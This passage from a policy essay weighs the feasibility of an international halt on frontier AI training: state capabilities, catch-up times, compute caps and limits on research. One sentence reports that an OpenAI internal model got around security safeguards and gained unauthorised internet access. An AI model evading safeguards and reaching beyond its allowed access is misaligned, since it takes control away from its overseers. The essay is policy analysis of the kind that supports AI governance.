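A developer that faces a ban at home can rent chips in another country within days, without moving any staff. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington in September to crack down on China's remote use of foreign data centres. In testimony to Congress, Clark (2025), also of Anthropic, warned that data centres for frontier training could shift overseas, as solar panel and battery production did. Although factories take years to move, America's share of world chip production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%.

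Renting abroad defeats a halt only if both the developer's home state and the host state allow it. The home state can apply its law to the company wherever it trains, and the host state can inspect the building. Some businesses already apply rules based on ownership. Anthropic refuses to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China or other restricted regions, as Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told the US Senate. But the fraudulent accounts behind the distillation campaigns show how easily a determined customer can hide its identity.

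Some governments own AI developers, so the regulator and the possible violator are the same party. Saudi Arabia controls both Aramco, which has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, and the AI company Humain. Other governments might protect a private company because they consider it vital. Stan quotes Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, who argues that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". OpenAI's leaders similarly write in *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that holds this view has less reason to let foreign inspectors into its companies.

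A state could also run a secret programme. Barnett points out that governments unwilling to open military data centres to inspection may be equally unwilling to open classified AI research. The refusal causes distrust even if there is no secret programme, because rivals can't tell whether one exists. Researchers might move to countries that don't cooperate with monitoring.

A government would find it harder to advance the frontier in secret while so few people can do the work, since others would probably notice if it recruited many of them. Barnett warns that this safeguard fails once AI systems can do the research. It may already be weakening. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

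### Which states could do what

A halt needs different things from different governments. Some could train a frontier model, while others could only provide the buildings or stop the supply of chips. This is a rough grouping for late 2026, and several countries belong in more than one row:

| What the state could do | States |
|---|---|
| Train at the frontier now | United States |
| Match today's frontier within about a year | China |
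| Follow within a few years | South Korea, France, United Kingdom, Japan, Canada; possibly India, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia |
| Host large data centres for foreign companies | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India |
| Control a step of chip production | Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, United States |

The United States and China are far ahead of other countries. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls American and Chinese companies far and away the leaders in frontier models. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing, but that Chinese developers are not far behind in model quality.

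South Korea looks like the most capable of the followers. It produced five notable models in 2025, and its government has chosen several teams to build national models. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 of its latest chips to the country's government and companies. A tenth of those chips working together, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 45 days.

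Mistral, in France, is Europe's only developer with models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission wants to help build several "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Britain has few frontier-scale chips of its own, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law applies to some of the people who build Google's best models.

The Gulf states have money and energy, and they are buying chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Each company's allocation could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. The approvals came with security and reporting conditions, so the US has some influence over how the companies use these chips, at least until the Gulf states can buy elsewhere.

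India's government had gathered about 38,000 subsidised AI chips by late 2025, but they belong to many providers and serve many small users. Japan has promised ¥10 trillion in public support for chips and AI by 2030. Its suppliers of chipmaking materials and equipment give it more influence over other countries' AI than its own models do.

Many of these figures describe approvals and plans, and large data-centre projects often run late. Even so, they suggest that a halt needs two governments today and perhaps ten within a few years. Including states needed only for chip production raises that to about a dozen.

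Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China claims it as its territory and objects when other countries treat it as a state. A coalition led by Washington and Beijing would need to have Taiwan's factories inspected without settling who governs the island. Taiwan would find it hard to accept Chinese inspectors in a TSMC factory, and Beijing might not trust a chip count made without them.

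### How much time a pause would buy

Scher and colleagues say the next developer would catch up in around six months if only the United States paused, and in a couple of years if China paused too. They cite a source for these figures but give no calculation, and they add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the present frontier to superintelligence.

Evidence from 2026 supports the first estimate, though that estimate may be slightly short. CAISI put the best Chinese models it tested six to eight months behind. Amodei said in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If American companies have stronger unreleased models, the real gap is longer.

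If American developers halted, Chinese companies would take longer to surpass the best American models than to match them. Surpassing them would require improvements that no American model had demonstrated, and Huawei makes only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. An American pause would therefore last longer if Washington kept its export controls than if it let Nvidia sell China the chips that American developers no longer needed.

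There are no good measurements of the lag for third countries, but the cost formula gives a rough check on the second estimate. As of mid-2025, the largest training run outside the United States and China was Mistral's, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The table assumes that Mistral's budget stays fixed and that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 49% a year.

| Training run to match | Wait if better methods cut the compute needed 3-fold a year | Wait if they cut it 10-fold a year |
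|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4, 2025) | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 10^27 FLOP (about the size of GPT-6 Astra, 2026) | 2.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 10^26 FLOP (the most that many of Anthropic's 2026 models used) | 1 year | 7 months |

The first row is close to where the frontier was when Scher and colleagues made their estimate. If gains are threefold a year, as they assumed, the wait is 2.1 years, which agrees with "a couple of years". With the faster gains that now seem more plausible for followers, the wait is little more than a year.

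The last row gives the shortest waits because Anthropic reached the frontier with much less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Mistral doesn't have Anthropic's methods, so seven months is probably too short. But a developer in a third country could start by downloading a Chinese open-weight model that is already within a year of the frontier, and several countries are buying enough chips to improve one.

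If the United States and China stopped and did nothing about anyone else, a wait of one to two years therefore looks more likely than one of two to three. These waits could be longer if methods improve more slowly without American and Chinese research.

### How two governments might bring in the rest

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition that includes the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. The two countries would form an executive council, which could later admit states with significant power or special influence over AI development. A small council can change the rules quickly, but most coalition members would accept limits they had little part in writing, which countries such as India and France might resent.

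Chip supply is probably the coalition's best means of pressure. The coalition could refuse to sell a country AI chips, or the equipment and materials for making them. That would be decisive against a government that had not yet bought much hardware. But a country that already had tens of thousands of modern chips could keep using them for years, so delay weakens the threat.

Scher and colleagues also suggest rewards, such as security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Anyone can download strong open-weight models, so most governments would gain more from chips to run them on, and from help with medical or scientific uses, than from access to existing models.

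If rewards fail, the coalition could impose sanctions and visa bans. South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states depend heavily on trade with both leaders, and on the United States for defence, so they would find it hard to hold out. The draft's last resort, attacking the hardware, would be a credible threat only against a weak state. France, Britain, India and Russia have nuclear weapons. Russia had no notable model in Stanford's 2025 count, but it could shelter researchers who wanted to continue.

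Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force could manage a small number of refusing states. If those states together held enough untracked hardware, tracking would no longer work. Refusal could also directly defeat limits on research, since nobody could check what scientists in those countries were doing. Barnett classes refusal as reversible because a government can change its mind.

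The two leading countries might be the hardest to inspect. They have the most chips and the greatest military interest in AI, and neither could use sanctions or force against the other without unacceptable consequences. The draft therefore lets each verify the other's compliance independently, which helps only if both open enough sites for the results to be convincing.

The plan also depends on the present balance of power. If other countries gained large chip industries or became less dependent on American and Chinese trade, the United States and China could no longer count on those countries to cooperate. Barnett lists geopolitical change among the developments that could make restraint impossible. Such change would make chips harder to track and violations harder to deter, and Barnett considers it difficult to reverse.

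### Firms and governments in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but does not ask the government to use them yet.

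Two American think tanks took up the idea. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged both governments to raise it at their September AI talks. The technology policy think tank IFP wanted the talks to produce joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare verification measures.

Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, calling on developers to slow down and setting out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. Amodei did not propose a halt, and wrote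 that pacing does not mean stopping training.

Rivals responded warmly, but their statements were not binding. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company was considering slowing its development of AI tools. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but also said that pacing doesn't mean stopping.

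Critics objected to the companies setting their own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to protect themselves.

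The Trump administration chose a voluntary approach. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

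The Chinese government rejected Amodei's essay within days. Its commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei was writing in a personal capacity. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against fear-mongering and confrontation. Chinese researchers argued in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary advantage into lasting barriers.

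The state newspaper has an obvious interest in that reading, but the researchers identified a real conflict in Amodei's plan. He asks China to cooperate on pacing while asking Washington to deny it chips and chipmaking equipment. Denying China chips means an American slowdown could last longer, but it also gives Beijing a reason to see any joint limit as a way to keep China behind.

Despite some hostility between them, the White House and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents during a state visit in September. A hotline doesn't limit anyone's training, but the two governments would need a channel like it to handle a suspected breach of a halt.

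On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

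Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for a significantly more powerful model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people.

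These delays show that a leading company can slow down for a while without being ruined. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of its announcement. But a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company acting alone would lose its place to an American rival before a Chinese one. A US law could stop American rivals from overtaking it, but not Chinese ones.

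Even the executives who favour a slowdown don't want a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In September, he had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks if developers used the time to study alignment. By the estimates above, an American pause alone would probably not provide that much time, but a joint pause with China might.

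## Whether the spread of weaker models undermines a halt at the frontier

Even a joint American and Chinese pause would leave strong models in wide circulation. Hence a common objection to a halt: capability close to the frontier is already everywhere, so stopping the leaders achieves nothing. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind the closed frontier, as Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Two slightly older ones, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

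The objection combines three claims: that other developers will overtake the leaders once the leaders stop, that weaker models are dangerous enough already, and that people can use weaker models to build stronger ones. Any of them could be true without the others.

The claim that rivals would overtake whoever halts comes mostly from politicians. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that in September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against asking safety-minded companies to stop alone, though he still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. As Vitalik Buterin describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Alexander's fallback plan is for those companies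 to build powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, use the lead to work on safety, and release the system just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin replies that this amounts to the same race that nationalists want.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Whether followers overtake depends on what falling costs do for rich and poor developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this in two steps. A developer spends i dollars on training, which at current chip prices buys b = f_h(i) operations. With current methods, those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where performance is something directly measurable, such as how well the model predicts text. Together the steps give

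p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

As chips get cheaper and methods improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. This is the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, for rich developers as well as poor ones, which is the performance effect.

Pilz and colleagues describe how one ability, "Capability X", spreads to three kinds of developer. Nobody can afford it at time 0. A large investor reaches it at time 1, a smaller company at time 2, and an individual at time 3, by which point the large investor has more advanced capabilities. In Heim and Pilz's version, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the large investor already has a more dangerous Capability Y when the smaller company gets X.

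Their example has no measured rates, but some can be taken from the training-run prices used so far. Suppose a rich developer spends $207 million on each training run and a poor one $2.07 million, enough today for 10^26 and 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that costs fall tenfold a year. The table gives each model's performance as the training compute needed to reach it in year 0.

| Year | Poor developer | Rich developer that continues | Rich developer that stops in year 0 |
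|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^26 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 10^28 | 10^26 |
| 3 | 10^27 | 10^29 | 10^26 |

The poor developer reaches the rich one's starting level after two years. If the rich developer has kept going, it is still a hundred times ahead.

This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets new methods at once, and that developers use only models they trained themselves. But the leaders' budgets have grown quickly. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that spending on the largest runs rose by a factor of about 3.6 a year from 2010 to 2022. At that rate, the rich developer's lead would grow from a hundredfold to more than 4,000-fold in three years. Better methods also encourage spending, because they make a large run more worthwhile. Epoch AI notes that investment in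 AI computing rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving.

Other departures from the model help the follower. Leaders sometimes publish their weights, and costs may fall faster for developers who are catching up. If costs fell tenfold a year for the poor developer but only sixfold for the rich one, and both kept their budgets constant, the rich developer's lead would shrink from about 100 times to 22 times in three years. The rich developer would have to raise its spending by two-thirds each year to keep its original lead.

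### A large lead in compute may be a small lead in ability

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson think the leaders' advantage will fade however much they spend. They rely on a formula for a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. With the table's numbers, the formula gives the poor developer's model a loss 0.10 higher than that of the continuing rich developer's model in year 0, but only 0.04 higher in year 3. The gap still shrinks to 0.05 if the rich developer's budget grows 3.6-fold a year.

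The evidence for this convergence is mixed. The best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have moved closer to the best models at any price. But when the researchers compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

A small difference in loss can also matter a great deal. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that is right 98% of the time will complete it only 13% of the time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson doubt that their model covers reinforcement learning or contests between adversaries. Much of the training that now makes agents capable is reinforcement learning, and hacking is a contest between adversaries, so I would be wary of applying their model to a halt.

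If extra compute barely improves a model, followers will soon catch up with the leaders, but the leaders' next models won't be much more dangerous than today's either. A halt would then achieve little because there would be little added danger to prevent.

### What changes when the leader stops

In the table's last column, the rich developer joins a halt in year 0. The performance effect ends for that developer because it is no longer allowed to use falling costs to build a stronger model, but the access effect continues. The poor developer catches up in year 2 and, if the halt doesn't bind it, is ten times ahead in year 3.

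Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern for technologies that reach a natural ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which the leaders had almost nothing to gain and others could catch up. But a halt sets a legal ceiling, which a developer outside the agreement can pass. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have the capability in question. A long pause might need global coordination and strict oversight of computing, and they warn that even this may not give full control.

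### Whether followers would overtake a stopped frontier

The table makes overtaking look too easy because it treats passing the frontier as no harder than reaching it. Once a follower catches up, copying no longer helps, and the follower has to do new research and usually carry out larger training runs too.

Past progress at the frontier came mostly from larger training runs. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the best model of early 2025 used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as the best model of 2023, enough to account for the whole improvement. Small developers also used compute less efficiently. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. The data exclude reasoning models, so they miss most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

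A small budget also makes it harder to find better methods. In experiments on the Transformer, Gundlach and colleagues found that an important improvement may look modest in a small test, so a developer might not recognise it without a large run. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have favoured methods that suit large runs because their companies kept building larger ones. Under a lasting limit, they might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

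Some evidence suggests that developers could pass a fixed capability level without better pre-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. Their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index still rose about half as fast as the open-weight frontier did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold at the closed frontier, or if pre-training could no longer improve. The developers of these models could also learn from closed models that were still improving, and a halt would end that improvement.

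Few cases show a developer with less computing taking the lead. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI, but Llama was no longer at the frontier by then. Smaller models have also beaten GPT-4 in specialities such as finance and coding assistance. The best example is Anthropic, which advanced the frontier in 2026 with training runs smaller than xAI's of the year before. This shows that a smaller final run can produce a leading model, but Anthropic has an enormous computing budget, so it doesn't show that a developer with little computing could do the same.

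A large Chinese company left outside a halt could plausibly take the lead within a year or two. There is little evidence that a university group or a start-up with a few million dollars could do the same in general ability.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company pause alone and publicly, invite others to join, and resume training if they don't. This limits how much of its lead the company can lose to large rivals. Irving acknowledges that the company must decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are responding, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

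Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends something similar for the United States in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a pause by one country can only be a step towards a wider one.

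### Harm from models below the frontier

Weaker models can already do harm, and stopping work on stronger ones would not prevent it. But most supporters of a halt want to avoid losing control of systems much more capable than today's. A halt could succeed at that while fraud and hacking with existing models got worse.

Puri estimates that ten old graphics chips could run a range of fraud and disinformation campaigns, and also measured how quickly small models are improving. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to average 35% on six standard tests fell about tenfold in a year. Puri cautions that developers may have tuned their models to such tests. Experiments with people provide more direct evidence. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive about politics than a human control group. In others, people identified AI-made faces and voices only about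 60% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time.

Limits on computing still restrict harms that need a lot of it, such as mass surveillance. But some disinformation campaigns are small. Puri based one of the simulations on a campaign around Brexit that involved only 50,000 to 100,000 posts.

Specialised models could be more dangerous and still escape a cap on training compute. Pilz and colleagues warn that tools similar to the protein model AlphaFold could play a crucial part in developing biological weapons. AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. That would cost around $200 at the H100 price used here, and the MIRI draft would allow it without any notice. A halt on general-purpose systems would need separate rules for such tools.

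A halt might also weaken defences. While frontier models keep improving, defenders can use the strongest ones to find security flaws before attackers with weaker models do. After a halt, the attackers' models catch up. Defenders with more chips could still run more copies of their models, but that may not help much in biology, where designing a toxic agent could remain easier than finding a cure.

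On the other hand, a halt that binds everyone limits how capable the attackers' models can become. In the table, the poor developer has a model worth 10^27 FLOP by year 3, but a halt at the rich developer's starting level would keep that model to 10^26 FLOP. Governments would also have more time to prepare for a known set of dangers, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

This protection is much weaker if the agreed level is already too high. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened company network for $168. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind on cyber, the lag that Barry found, anyone may be able to download a model that can do the same by the middle of 2027. A halt at today's frontier would allow this, but a ceiling as low as the MIRI draft's would probably delay it, because it would also stop the companies that train the strongest open models.

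### Using weaker models to build stronger ones

Existing models can help with AI research even if training larger ones is banned. Using the AI Futures Project's forecasts, Lifland roughly estimates that making every new model wait 60 to 90 days before it assists with AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months. Postponing a single pre-training run by six weeks, while research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both figures are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the second is slightly too low. But they suggest that a halt on large runs would leave much of the danger in place if companies could keep using their best models to search for better methods.

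Small groups have less to gain from using AI models as researchers, because running the models takes computing power too. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $96 million a year to run, before paying for any experiments. The leading companies and a few states are therefore best able to turn today's models into stronger ones, and a halt has to bind them anyway.

### When the objection holds

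The spread of weaker models would undermine a halt that binds only the leading developers and lasts longer than their lead. Their lead over the best Chinese companies is probably six to twelve months. Their lead over a developer with a hundredth of a leader's budget is about two years if costs fall tenfold a year, and longer if passing the frontier is much harder than reaching it. The spread of weaker models would also undermine a halt if models at the agreed level can already cause a catastrophe, or if a small group can use them to build something that can.

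The spread of weaker models does not undermine a halt at the frontier if the halt binds every developer with the resources to pass the agreed level, that level is safely below the point where control becomes doubtful, and the compute ceiling falls as methods improve. Weaker models could then spread to everyone, with all the misuse that follows, but the systems the halt was meant to prevent would still not exist.

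## Whether a halt would slow the fall in costs

How quickly a compute ceiling has to come down depends on how quickly methods improve, and a halt would change that. The estimates that the compute needed falls threefold or tenfold a year come from years when companies spent billions on experiments and trained ever larger models. Applying those rates to a halt assumes that all this work would continue. Some of it couldn't, because nobody could legally test a new method in a run above the ceiling. How much would stop depends on how much compute researchers need to find better methods, and on whether the halt restricts research as well as training.

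### How much computing new methods have taken

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first attempt to measure this. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, listed 36 improvements to pre-training used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. The last column below gives that speed as an equivalent number of H100s.

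| Innovation | Year | Compute for all experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's training across many chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 51 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run part of the Transformer) | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several words at once) | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | Unknown |

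A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training runs. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers only had to check the speed, though some of the checks took hundreds of chips.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019 and a cap of 8 H100s would each have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers could also use compute more sparingly or run their chips for longer, which would further weaken the cap's effect.

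The MIRI draft's ceiling is much looser than either of those caps. None of the 36 innovations reached 10^24 FLOP, even counting all the experiments in a paper together, so the ceiling would have blocked none of them on size alone. Two-thirds took less than 10^22 FLOP, so their inventors would not have had to report anything. The ceiling also applies to each run rather than to a company's total, so a company with 100,000 H100s could finish about 300 runs of 10^24 FLOP every 90 days.

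Newer innovations, however, have taken more computing. Among those that needed training runs, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year, while hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10^22 FLOP. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level may begin to slow progress. But researchers had more chips every year and may have run bigger experiments than they needed.

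The published papers also leave out a lot of computing. They rarely mention failed experiments, and tests of whether a method still helps in a large model often come later. Barnett's list excludes post-training and anything closed companies kept secret. The result for the 8-H100 cap looks especially doubtful, because 13 of the innovations have no hardware figure. Ten of those 13 used more than 10^22 FLOP, so they probably ran on large clusters.

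### Gains that show only at scale

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) is more optimistic that limits on computing would slow research. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago divided innovations into those that help models of any size and those that help only large ones, and tested several on a language model with 165 million parameters. Three innovations that work at any size, including FlashAttention, together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5.

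The innovations that depend on scale have produced far larger gains. Josephson estimates these gains at 10 to 50 times or more in large models, and credits them with perhaps 99% of all the improvement so far. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the Transformer and its descendants. Another example is multi-query attention, a memory-saving method from 2019. Researchers first tried it on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only as models grew.

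These findings can be reconciled because Barnett measured the cost of inventing a method, while Josephson focused on the scale at which its benefits appear. The Transformer's original experiments would cost about $80 at $2.95 per H100-hour, but its largest advantages appeared in training runs hundreds of times larger. A laboratory under a strict cap could still invent an equally important method, but might not recognise its value.

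Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of automating AI research, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that progress has not slowed even though there are fewer frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many of the gains that depend on scale. That may be right, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would still allow such experiments, since 325 H100s can run for 90 days before they reach it. A cap would have to be much lower, or cover a company's total computing, to stop them.

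### The case for limiting research itself

The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues give three reasons. The first is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls steadily each year. If it falls threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters would have to drop to about five after one year to give the same protection. Eventually home computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

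Sudden jumps in efficiency are another danger. One estimate is that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments could anticipate a steady trend and lower their limits in time, but a jump might give them no warning.

Their third worry is that someone will find a way to build AI that needs little computing power, perhaps without deep learning. People learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. A regime that relies on counting chips would be nearly useless against such methods.

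The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on methods for training AI outside monitored sites, and on improving AI chips and their manufacture. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. The coalition's technical body would decide which restricted work to allow under supervision and which to ban. Member states could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

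### Checking what researchers do

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. For comparison, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics.

American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and offers of asylum. Medium-sized training runs would provide another check, because developers would be allowed to use only approved methods in them, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done banned research.

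Inspectors could also enter a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal decision, up to 20 times a year in each country. But that decision needs a consensus of the executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites.

The draft draws on earlier controls on dangerous knowledge. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created, even when a private citizen produces it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre helped keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. In 1975, biologists agreed among themselves not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

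Machine learning research is harder to restrict than bomb design. Barnett's list of 36 innovations suggests whom governments would need to monitor. Companies produced 29 of them, and governments can find companies fairly easily. The other seven came from academia. Six of the 36 came from Britain, Germany, Canada or Singapore, which an agreement between only the United States and China would not cover. The list probably undercounts innovations from outside those two countries, because Meta and DeepSeek tend to cite their own work.

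Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed. Research on general-purpose AI is also hard to separate from research on specialized AI, because a faster way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general-purpose one.

A ban on publishing would also limit freedom of inquiry by stopping scientists from sharing mathematical ideas, many of which have harmless uses. It might be unconstitutional in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech. American export rules also restricted cryptography until 1996.

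Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They suggest starting with limits on funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. These limits would probably slow followers considerably even if some secret work continued, because followers rely heavily on published methods.

### When AI systems do the research

Limits on researchers rest on the assumption that progress depends on people. The best evidence that this is changing comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results and data on computing and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024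 to October 2025, the comparison period given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't properly check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

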